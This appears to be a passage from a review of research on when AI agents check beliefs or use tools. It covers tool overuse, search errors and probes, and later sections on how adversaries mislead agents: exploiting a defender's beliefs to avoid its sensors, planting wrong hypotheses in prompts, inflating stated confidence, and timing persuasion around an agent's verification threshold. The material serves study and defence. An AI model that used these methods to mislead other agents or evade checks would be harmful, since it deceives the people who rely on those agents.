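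| Model | Arithmetic: tool needed | Arithmetic: not needed | Facts: tool needed | Facts: not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

The smallest model used the calculator more often on problems it could solve alone than on those it could not. Qwen3-8B made many needless tool calls for arithmetic but failed to make two-thirds of the factual searches it needed, so a single change to its threshold for using tools would not fix both problems.

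Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict from these models' hidden states whether a tool was needed. The probes were often right, and the need was easier to predict for arithmetic than for facts. A second set of probes was trained to predict whether the model would call the tool. By the last layers, just before the model starts to write, the two sets relied on nearly unrelated patterns. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need for a tool, the first set had predicted the need correctly.

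Cheng and colleagues describe this as models knowing that they need a tool and failing to act, as do Sun, Liu and colleagues. That may be too strong, because a probe learns from labeled examples and might detect something simple that correlates with failure, such as the number of digits in a sum. A designer can still use the signal. Sun, Liu and colleagues used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by 1.7%.

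### What searching is worth to a model

Wu and colleagues measured how well models choose whether to use a tool. They ran each model on every question under three conditions: with no tool, with a tool it had to use, and with a tool it could choose to use. They tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator.

They separate three things that a decision to call a tool depends on:

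- **Need** is whether the model's answer without the tool falls short of an acceptable score.
- **Utility** is the score with the tool minus the score without it.
- **Affordability** is whether the gain justifies the cost. If the budget allows only K calls, the best policy makes the K calls with the largest gains.

The need for a search limits its utility, because an answer that already scores 0.9 out of 1 without one can gain at most 0.1. Utility measures the actual change in score on one question, so unlike the value of information, it can be negative if the model uses the search result badly.

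In the main task, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other things mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. The score is the share of claims that another language model judged correct after searching the web. The last column takes the better of the first two scores for each question, which gives the best possible result in hindsight. Percentages show how often the model searched.

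| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
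| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of questions, close to the 39% that was best in hindsight, but it scored the same as with no search. Searching on a random 32% would have done about as well. Its problem was poor choice of questions, so changing its threshold for searching would not have helped much. GPT-OSS-120B searched about as often but chose better, scoring 0.72 where random searches at the same rate would have scored about 0.66.

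No real policy could reach the figures in the last column, because it would have to know both results in advance. Luck also raises these figures. If searching made no difference and each answer scored 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average would be 0.85 with or without searching, but the better of the two answers would average 0.875. Luck probably explains some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 for GPT-5.5.

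### When an unneeded search does harm

Answers were grouped by score into low, middle and high bands, with the high band starting at 0.9. Without search, 350 of GPT-OSS-120B's 500 answers scored below 0.9. Searching moved 44% of these into a higher band, but it also moved 32% of the 150 high-band answers into a lower one. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because a score in the high band can only stay there or fall.

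Searching can make a correct answer worse. Without searching, GPT-OSS-120B answered a question about "Sky Blue" by describing the color, and got every claim right. When it had to search, the results were about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey. The model wrote about the clubs instead, and its score fell to 0.58.

Constant search hurt GPT-5.5 more on a set of 314 short factual questions, such as who performed at a particular Super Bowl. Its score fell from 0.65 without search to 0.57, while all six open models improved by at least 0.25. A model that used search results correctly should not do worse on average with them, so the drop suggests that GPT-5.5 sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one it had found. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to search, it searched on 49% of questions and scored 0.66. The best policy in hindsight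 would have searched on only 11% and scored 0.76.

Models also managed search budgets badly. Wu and colleagues gave them $10,000 for 500 questions, set a price per search, and updated the number of remaining searches after each question. Most models searched less as the price rose but still exceeded the budget. When the prompt gave the price and the number of searches so far, but models had to calculate how many remained, every model exceeded its budget. A program outside the model can easily enforce a budget, but it also needs a way to choose which questions to search for.

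### Predicting need and predicting benefit

Wu and colleagues trained probes on the six open models to predict whether a model needed help with a question. For most of the models, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer about whether it needed help. When searches in the main task were limited to 40% of questions, reserving them for the questions with the highest predicted need, rather than letting the model search until its allowance ran out, raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and one Qwen model's from 0.74 to 0.78.

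They trained other probes to predict whether a search would improve the answer. The table shows the probes' AUROC averaged over the six models, where 0.50 is again no better than guessing.

| Task | Need | Benefit | Benefit, with a description of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing people, places and things | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Questions from real users | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

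Benefit was harder to predict than need, though only slightly on two of the three tasks. Describing the tool to the model did not help overall. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that need depends only on the model and the question, while benefit also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. Before the search, the model's hidden states contain little information about those two additional factors. Even need was much harder to predict here than in the tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues, perhaps because these questions are messier.

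Accurately predicting that a model needs help can still trigger a useless check. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, one Mistral model scored 0.51 when it decided for itself when to use a calculator, which it did on 5% of problems. When the probe triggered the calculator instead, on 43% of problems, the score fell to 0.43. The model needed help with many of those problems but couldn't use the calculator reliably.

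### Words that set off a search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial models with the search tools their vendors supply, whereas the tests so far used settings that researchers had built. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about common knowledge and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training data ended. Each question had an extra option for "not enough information". An agent should search for the news questions and answer the common-knowledge questions directly.

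GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions, and both got 83% of the news questions right. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it answered correctly 42 times and wrongly 20 times, and it chose "not enough information" 90 times even though it had a search tool that could have found the answer.

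About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest", but only one of the common-knowledge questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan compared how often the models searched on news questions with and without these cues.

| Model | With a time cue | Without a time cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

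All of these questions were about facts from the same two days, so the models should have been about equally unable to answer either group without searching. The difference between the two columns therefore suggests that wording is part of what triggers a search. It can't be the only trigger for GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, since they still searched on most questions without a cue.

The prompt may explain some of the effect. Grok and Mistral were instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know, which could have made them look for words about time. But GPT-5 mini never received this instruction because of a programming error, and its rate still fell by 16 percentage points. Questions without cues might also differ in other ways, such as being easier to guess. A cleaner test would use the same question with and without the word "recent".

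An agent that relies on time-related words to decide when to search would be poorly protected against outdated memories. For example, a request to send a parcel to a regular customer contains no such words, even if the customer moved last week and the agent remembers the old address.

The study has other serious limits. Each model answered each question only once. The software marked every Gemini response as a search, so Gemini's search rate is unknown. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku may reflect errors in how the software handled its answers. Some answer keys were wrong, and some questions referred to "the article" without identifying it. Without search, the models correctly answered 69% to 79% of the news questions they attempted, so some of these questions didn't need a search. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so their search rates are weak evidence of how often the products people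 use at the end of 2026 search.

### Should agents hold back?

Researchers disagree about whether agents should search less. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that an agent should use an external tool only when it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. They call such tool use epistemically necessary.

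Wang, Qian and colleagues give the example of two agents asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. One looks up each man, and the other answers from what it learned in training. Both answer correctly, but the researchers consider the lookups a fault. They argue that every task takes some minimum effort, and that a tool only moves part of this effort outside the agent. An agent that keeps handing over tasks it could do itself gets no practice at them, so its reasoning doesn't improve. Under their rule, an agent estimates its probability of succeeding without tools and uses a tool only if that probability is below a threshold α.

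Plenty of evidence shows that models use tools needlessly. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) define the overuse rate as the share of all questions on which a model uses a tool even though it could answer without one. On a set of school math problems, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was over 50%. They then trained models on worked examples that explained at each step whether a tool was needed. This cut tool use by 24% and improved performance by 37%.

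Zeng and colleagues found that tools lowered most models' scores on math problems they could usually solve alone. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99% to 95% and Gemini 3's from 98% to 86%. On problems the models usually failed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 11% to 17% and Gemini 3's from 12% to 63%. Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems by the models' scores without tools, which exaggerates both the drops and the gains for the same reason as in Wu and colleagues' data.

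Researchers trace part of agents' overuse of tools to training that rewards only right answers and doesn't penalize needless calls. Tool calls rose by 65% during one such training run. When the researchers changed the reward to favor fewer calls, a 7-billion-parameter model made 67% fewer calls and stayed about as accurate.

Searching can also make a model less likely to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), access to search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24% on average but made models 12.8% worse at declining questions that have no answer.

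Much of this evidence comes from math, where the problem contains everything needed to solve it. A model can learn to do without a calculator, but it can't learn from practice that a customer has moved. The argument about practice also applies only while a model is learning, because answering from memory doesn't improve a model whose weights are fixed after release. Wang, Qian and colleagues offer no experiment showing that needless tool use holds a model back.

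Skipping a needed check can also do more harm than making a needless one. Sun, Liu and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. The models cut back on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call per task it cut. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy, so the harm depends on the model. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some of them, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described tool calls without making them.

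In Wu and colleagues' main task, Mistral3.1-24B never searched and scored 0.70, when searching every time would have given it 0.83. All six open models scored higher by always searching than by never searching, with gains of 0.11 to 0.20. For GPT-5.5 the gain was only 0.01, which suggests that searching less makes more sense for a model that can already answer most of the questions without searching.

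Wang, Qian and colleagues could reply that the missed searches were epistemically necessary, so their rule would have required them. But to follow the rule, the agent has to recognize these cases. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved over 90% of the time without tools, yet it and Gemini 3 often made none on problems they almost always got wrong. If an agent overestimates its chance of success, a rule to hold back will make it miss more of the checks it needs.

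The rule also depends on α, which Wang, Qian and colleagues let the designer choose and vary with tolerance for risk. α should rise with the stakes. If it does, an agent that checks only when necessary could still check most of its beliefs before a high-stakes action.

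## When nothing looks wrong: exploiting an agent that does not check

An agent can remain overconfident because it uses its beliefs to decide where to look. If it never looks at the evidence against a wrong belief, its surprise, disagreement and uncertainty all stay low, and no trigger rule based on them will make it check. Anyone who knows what the agent believes can exploit this.

### Why a wrong belief can last

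*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) describes a patient who often takes a cold medicine. She is sure that she rarely recovers quickly without it, but unsure how quickly she recovers with it, so she keeps track only of the colds she treats.

Suppose half of her colds end quickly whether she takes the medicine or not, but she is certain that only 20% do without it. She learns that half of her treated colds end quickly, and concludes that the medicine raises her chance of a quick recovery by 30 percentage points. If a quick recovery is worth $40 to her and the medicine costs $8, she expects to gain $4 each time she takes it, but she actually loses $8. She could find the mistake by counting how many of her untreated colds end quickly, but she sees no reason to because she thinks she already knows.

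In this model, she could go back to the information at any time. An AI agent that logs everything could make the same mistake if it never queried the log. In Schwartzstein's earlier model, from *Selective Attention and Learning*, by contrast, a person cannot later recall anything they ignored.

The patient is never surprised either. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that people who attend only to what they consider useful never notice an outcome they had assumed to be impossible. The researchers accept that this is unrealistic, because some events are hard to ignore. But people can miss even conspicuous events, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a well-known experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counting passes in a film of basketball players often failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk across the court.

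Doubt protects against this kind of error. If the patient had been unsure enough about her untreated colds, she would have tracked them too and found her mistake. Large errors can last longer than small ones because someone who badly underestimates an effect is less likely to think it worth measuring.

### Choosing sensors by uncertainty and stakes

Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, study an opponent who exploits such an error. In their game, a defender cannot see the whole situation and chooses which sensors to read before each move. The defender assumes that the attacker will use the strategy that works best against someone who sees everything, but the attacker can use a different one.

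The defender's rule for choosing sensors is a version of rational inattention. For each state the world might be in, the defender multiplies two numbers:

- **Uncertainty** is the entropy of the question "Is the world in this state?" It is 1 bit if the defender thinks the probability is 50%, and zero if it thinks the probability is 0% or 100%.
- **Stakes** are the difference in value between the best and worst actions in that state.

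The defender adds up these products and reads the sensor that should reduce the total most. It can keep reading sensors until its budget runs out or the total falls below a set level, α. Unlike a fixed threshold on uncertainty, this rule ignores facts that would not affect the defender's choice. Karabag and colleagues compare the defender to a driver who needs to know whether the car ahead is slowing down but can ignore the speeds of other cars.

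After reading its sensors, the defender takes the action with the highest expected value, on the assumption that it will know the state from the next step on. Karabag and colleagues prove that if the total is never above α, the defender's expected loss, compared with seeing everything, is at most

α / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The defender loses at most α at each step, so its total discounted loss is at most α + γα + γ²α + … = α/(1 − γ). With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the total is at most 0.5.

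The bound holds only if the defender assigns the true probabilities to the states, which requires the attacker to behave as the defender expects.

### Certain and wrong

A two-state example shows how much depends on that condition. The state is either Left or Right and never changes. The defender earns 1 at each step if its action matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. The defender is certain that the state is Left, but it is actually Right. The only sensor gives the same reading in both states.

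The defender is certain, so its uncertainty about each state is zero. The total is then zero however high the stakes, so the formula gives a loss of zero. But the defender picks the wrong action forever and earns nothing, while a defender that knew the state would earn 1 at every step. The actual loss is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, which is the largest loss possible in this game.

No available sensor could have helped there, but one could in another of their examples. The attacker first goes left or right, and the world then settles into an upper or lower state on that side. One sensor shows up or down, and the other shows left or right. The defender then chooses between two actions. The correct action for "up" on one side is wrong for "up" on the other, and the same is true of "down". A correct action earns 1 per step on the left and slightly less on the right, say 0.9, so the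 defender expects the attacker to go right.

Given that expectation, the up/down sensor removes all of the defender's uncertainty and the left/right sensor removes none, so the defender reads only the up/down sensor. If the attacker goes right, the defender earns a total of 8.1 when γ = 0.9. If the attacker goes left, the defender chooses the wrong action every time and earns nothing, even though its sensor readings look just as it expects.

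A reading of "left" would have been infinitely surprising, because the defender gave it a probability of zero. But the defender could detect this only by reading the sensor. It also updates its beliefs only from its sensors and its own actions, so the missing rewards don't alert it. An agent that could observe its own losses would be harder to fool for long.

### The games on a computer

Karabag and colleagues also simulated a game on an 11-by-11 grid. The defender moves along the top row, and the attacker tries to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. Before each move, the defender can sense the attacker's horizontal or vertical position, but not both. The sensor is right 70% of the time and otherwise off by one square.

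If a defender sees everything, an attacker gains nothing by moving sideways early, because the defender has time to follow. The defender therefore expects sideways moves only near the end and rarely reads the horizontal sensor in the first six steps. An attacker that exploits this moves sideways during those steps.

| Attacker's behaviour | What the defender can see | Defender's average result |
|---|---|---|
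| As expected | Everything | −0.894 |
| As expected | One coordinate at a time | −0.958 |
| Exploits the defender's beliefs | One coordinate at a time | −2.876 |

The result is the negative of the final distance between the players, slightly discounted for time. Limited sight worsens the result for the defender by only 0.064 if the attacker behaves as expected, but by about 31 times as much if the attacker exploits the defender's beliefs.

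Looking did not always help. At one point the horizontal sensor usually gave the attacker's true position, but the defender treated these readings as noise. As a simplified example, suppose the defender is 99% sure that the attacker is in column 6 and gives column 7 the other 1%. The sensor reads 7, which it would do 70% of the time if the attacker were in column 7 and 15% of the time if it were in column 6. By Bayes' rule, the probability of column 7 rises only to 4.5%. The defender worked out the attacker's position as it used the horizontal sensor more, but by then it had little time to move.

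In 100 randomly generated games, choosing sensors by uncertainty and stakes worked better than choosing them by uncertainty alone or at random. But the attacker gained by exploiting the defender's beliefs under every method except perfect information.

These tests favour the attacker, which knows what the defender's sensors showed and what strategy the defender expects. Someone trying to fool a real agent would usually have to guess at least part of this. But the simulated attacker plans only one step ahead, so it would not find the trick of going left in the earlier example, which takes two. An attacker that plans further ahead could do more damage.

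### When the agent's own records cannot help

The defender at least had a sensor it could have read. In *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, Huang (2026) asks when an agent can tell from its own records whether what it remembers is good enough for its task. Suppose an agent stores customers' addresses but not when it received them. This is adequate if customers rarely move, but may not be if they move often.

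The answer depends on the total variation distance between two probability distributions, one over the records an agent would have if its memory were adequate and one over the records it would have if its memory were inadequate. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0, where each possible record is as likely in one case as in the other, to 1, where the records always reveal whether the memory is adequate.

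When the two cases are equally likely to begin with, even the best rule for telling them apart is wrong with probability (1 − distance)/2, or 50% when the distance is 0. An agent calculates its surprise, disagreement and confidence from its own records, so at that distance these signals have zero sensitivity, in signal detection terms, and cannot distinguish the cases at any threshold.

Huang's Theorem 6 gives the value of an outside check that always reveals the truth:

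value of the check = (T × r / 2) × (1 − distance)

T is the number of periods in which the agent will act, and r is its loss per period if it makes the wrong choice about whether to rely on its memory. The table uses T = 100 and r = $2.

| Total variation distance | Error rate using records alone | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $100 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $50 |
| 0.9 | 5% | $10 |
| 1 | 0% | $0 |

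An outside check is most useful when the agent's own records contain no sign of whether there is a problem. In those cases, an agent whose rule is to wait for such a sign would do no better than chance at choosing when to check.

If the records are uninformative and the check is right only 90% of the time, checking lowers the error rate from 50% to 10%, so the check is worth $80. The formula assumes that wrongly trusting the memory costs as much as wrongly distrusting it, that the agent has another method that works when its memory is inadequate, and that the agent decides only once. Huang also assumes that the records don't include the agent's losses. If they did, for instance because the agent heard about returned parcels, the distance could rise above zero.

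The assumption of equal odds matters most for a confident agent. If the records reveal nothing and the agent sees only a 1% chance that its memory is inadequate, the check is worth $2 under Huang's more general formula. If the agent sees no chance of that, the check is worth nothing. The formula can justify a check only if the agent allows that it might be wrong, so it would not have helped the defender that was certain the state was Left.

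### A wrong hypothesis in the prompt

An agent built on a language model chooses what to search for and which results to open. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether a wrong suggestion from a user changes those choices.

The experiment used 200 small collections of documents about invented people and works, each with a question such as who wrote a certain book. In each collection, three documents supported the right answer, three supported a wrong one, and the rest were irrelevant. The right answer came from firsthand records made at the time and the wrong one from later accounts, so an agent that read both had a reason to prefer the right one. Agents could make up to eight calls in total to search or open documents. In one version, the user only asked the question. In another, the user also suggested the wrong person, admitted to being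 unsure, and asked the agent to check.

The table shows how often each agent found and opened at least one document supporting the right answer, first without the suggestion and then with it.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Found evidence for the right answer | Opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% |
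| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% |

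Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

The two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, mostly failed to find the evidence. The share of searches that included the suggested name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. The search tool matched keywords, so these searches tended to return documents that named the wrong person. The models may have been looking for support for the suggested name, or they may just have copied it from the prompt. Qwen3-Next usually found the evidence but often didn't open it.

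MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku usually opened the evidence but still made more mistakes when the user suggested someone. Among the trials in which MiniMax had opened a document supporting the right answer, it wrongly named the suggested person 45% of the time, compared with 23% when the user had suggested nobody. For GLM-5, the figure was 25%, compared with 1%. Like the defender on the grid, these models could receive accurate information and fail to act on it.

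Some trust in the user is reasonable, since accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points when the user suggested the right person. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers asked the agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, so the models may have been deferring to the user more than protecting a belief of their own. This makes little difference to someone who wants to mislead an agent, but it makes the study weaker evidence that agents' own mistakes steer their searches.

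The three models that withstood the wrong suggestion were still affected by the order of search results. In a separate test, the first page always showed one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document, and agents could make only three calls. Putting the wrong document ahead of the right one raised wrong answers by 15 to 26 points for these three models, and by 66 points for MiniMax. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It gave the wrong answer in none of those 58 trials and in 43% of the rest. When Xiao and Yu put all the evidence in the prompt, so agents did not have to search, they detected an effect of order in only one of the ten models.

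Past work can also keep an agent on an unproductive approach. After ten recorded steps along a dead end, Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long but neutral history. Seven other models showed smaller effects, ranging from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis often helped after a wrong suggestion. It raised accuracy by 40 points for Sol, 30 for Luna and 23 for Qwen3-Next. GLM-5 also gained 30 points, though it opened hardly any more of the evidence. But MiniMax opened the evidence 7 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. A rule that only makes an agent look at more documents may therefore not be enough. The documents in these tests were typically only 17 or 18 words long, so the results could differ with real web pages.

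### Stated confidence can move without new evidence

Input that adds no relevant evidence can change a model's stated confidence, which is a further weakness of trigger rules based on it. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that crafted input could reduce models' average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed their answers. The direct harm would be needless checks, because lower confidence would make an agent check more.

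An increase in confidence is more dangerous because it can stop an agent from checking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* that the tone of a prompt can cause such an increase. Across eight tasks and three small open models, an approving tone raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10. Critical and irrelevant remarks also raised it, but by less. With the approving tone, the correlation between stated confidence and the models' internal probabilities for their answers fell from 0.27 to 0.13.

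The increase is small, but it matters near a threshold. If an agent checks whenever its confidence is below 8.5, it would check a belief at the original average but not one at the new average. Zhang and colleagues advise against deciding when a model should abstain by using scores that change with the prompt, and the same reasoning applies to deciding when it should check. Both studies used models that are old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain.

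### Why never checking is usually worse

Supporters of trigger rules can reply that an agent that never checks is even easier to exploit. An adversary has to keep the trigger signal low to fool an agent with a trigger rule, while an agent that never checks will act on any false belief it already has. In Karabag and colleagues' random games, defenders did better when they read more sensors, and the attacker could also exploit a defender that read none.

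But reading one sensor can be worse than reading none, as in the example where the attacker goes left or right. The table gives the defender's total reward, using the same numbers as before and assuming that up and down are equally likely.

| Sensors the defender reads | Attacker goes right, as expected | Attacker goes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.5 |
| Up/down only | 8.1 | 0 |
| Both | 8.1 | 9 |

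A defender that reads no sensors has to guess and is right half the time. One that reads only the up/down sensor does twice as well against the expected attacker, but the other attacker can make it wrong every time. One that reads both sensors does best in each case, and the attacker no longer gains by going left.

The weakness therefore comes from relying on internal signals alone, and a little doubt would correct it here. Suppose the defender assigns a 5% probability to the attacker having gone left, and keeps reading sensors until its total of uncertainty times stakes is below 0.1. After it reads the up/down sensor, the total is still 0.54, so it reads the left/right sensor too. Any probability above about 0.6% would have the same effect. A designer could build in a minimum level of doubt, but the defender would then make needless checks whenever the attacker behaves as expected.

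This works only if going left is among the possibilities the defender considers. If all of an agent's models leave out the truth, being unsure which one is right won't direct it to the right check. The agent would also need some checks that it runs however sure it is, such as confirming the customer's address before every expensive delivery.

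## Senders who expect to be checked

The attacker in the last section profited because the defender assigned the wrong probabilities. But a sender can influence when the agent checks even if the agent's probabilities are all correct. A sender is a party that supplies information to the agent and has an interest in what the agent does.

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). The sender chooses what to investigate and commits to reporting the result honestly. The receiver, who makes the decision, knows how the sender designed the investigation and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

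In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If she hears nothing, she acquits everyone, and if the prosecutor reveals everything, she convicts only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, and half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

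The judge's beliefs are correct on average. She believes 60% of defendants have a 50% chance of being guilty and is certain the other 40% are innocent, which averages out to the true figure of 30%. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 70% of cases correctly, the same share as if she had acquitted everyone.

### Shaping when the receiver looks

The judge cannot investigate for herself, but the receiver in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) can pay to learn the truth after hearing from the sender. Suppose a supplier wants a purchasing agent to accept a part, and 30% of parts are sound. The agent loses 1 if it accepts a faulty part or rejects a sound one, so without a check it accepts when it is at least 50% sure that the part is sound. The supplier knows only that the agent's cost of checking is equally likely to be anything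 from 0 to 1/r, so a higher r means cheaper checks on average.

If the agent is 90% sure that a part is sound, it will accept the part and be wrong 10% of the time, so the value of information is 0.1, and the agent checks if its cost is lower. In general, with μ as the agent's belief that the part is sound,

probability of checking = r × (the smaller of μ and 1 − μ)

With r = 1, the agent checks 50% of the time when its belief is 0.5 and 10% of the time when its belief is 0.9. The supplier can't raise the agent's average belief above 0.3, but it can influence when the agent checks by choosing how to spread beliefs around that average.

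The supplier may choose a spread that leads to more checks if it gets more parts accepted. If good news is to leave the agent 90% sure of a part, the supplier can give it about only a third of all parts, and the agent accepts that 33%. If good news leaves the agent only 50% sure, the supplier can give it about 60% of parts. The agent checks half of those and rejects half of the ones it checks, so it accepts 45% of all parts. With r = 1 and free disclosure, the supplier therefore chooses to leave the agent 50% sure, despite the checks.

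Under Lukyanov and Safaryan's formula, the supplier starts to disclose more once the highest possible cost of a check falls below 0.75. The table assumes that disclosure is free.

| Highest cost of a check | Agent's belief after good news | Share of parts given good news | Checks after good news | Parts accepted | Agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking possible | 50% | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0.30 |
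| 1 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 0.23 |
| 0.67 | 58% | 52% | 63% | 38% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 42% | 59% | 35% | 0.09 |

The last column includes what the agent spends on checks. In the bottom row, the agent would have lost 0.15 if the supplier had kept its good news at 50%. The rest of the improvement, from 0.15 to 0.09, comes from the supplier's response to the threat of a check.

### Why a receiver may never need to check

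The threat of a check can influence a sender even if the agent never checks. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021; published 2023) proves that the sender has an optimal policy under which the receiver never investigates. The sender can first disclose whatever the receiver would have found out, which leaves the receiver no reason to look further and the sender no worse off.

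The proof requires that the sender can disclose anything for free and that the receiver can buy any kind of information in exactly the amount it wants. The main example uses Sims's entropy-based cost of attention.

The same supplier and agent show how this works. Let λ be the price of attention, so that settling a fifty-fifty question completely costs 0.69λ. Matysková and Montes's formula implies that the agent accepts a part without investigating if its belief is at least

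1 / (1 + e^(−1/λ))

The supplier's best policy is to bring the agent exactly to that level for as many parts as it can, and to reveal that the rest are faulty.

| Price of attention (λ) | Belief needed to accept without investigating | Parts accepted | Faulty parts accepted, as a share of all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation possible | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 48% | 18% |
| 1 | 73% | 41% | 11% |
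| 0.5 | 88% | 34% | 4% |

The agent never investigates in any of these rows, yet its mistakes fall from 30% of parts to 4%. Someone reading its logs would see an unused search tool and might remove it to simplify the system. If the supplier found out about the removal, mistakes would return to 30%.

The agent in effect uses a trigger rule based on low confidence, and the supplier knows the threshold and aims for it. This does limited damage here because the supplier has to reach the threshold with real evidence, so an agent that demands 88% confidence gets parts that are sound 88% of the time.

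### When cheaper checks leave the receiver worse off

Matysková and Montes prove that making information easier for the receiver to acquire never helps the sender. With two possible states and two possible actions, it never hurts the receiver either, provided that the sender can gain from persuasion and certain ties do not arise. It can hurt the receiver when there are more than two actions.

Their example has five actions and a sender who is more cautious than the receiver. Suppose a share price is equally likely to rise or fall, and an agent (the receiver) can make a large or small trade in either direction, or none. The agent and its adviser (the sender) both want to get the direction right, but once the agent knows the direction, it prefers a large trade and the adviser prefers a small one. If the agent can't investigate, the adviser tells it just enough to be 87.5% sure of the direction,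 because if the agent were any surer, it would make a large trade.

Now suppose the agent can investigate, with an attention penalty of 15 on a scale where loss is the squared distance from the ideal trade. An agent that was 87.5% sure would look further, and might then make a large trade. To prevent this, the adviser leaves it only 84.4% sure. The agent still does not investigate, but it now gets the direction wrong 15.6% of the time instead of 12.5%, and its average loss rises from 2.00 to 2.25. If the attention penalty falls far enough, the adviser can no longer keep the agent to small trades and reveals everything.

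In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the receiver can lose even with only two states and two actions, because disclosure now has a cost for the sender, as when a supplier must pay for tests. They set this cost at κ times the variance of the beliefs that disclosure produces. The table uses their formulas for 20% sound parts, κ = 2.5, and a fall in the highest cost of a check from 1 to 0.5.

| | Checks cost up to 1 | Checks cost up to 0.5 |
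|---|---|---|
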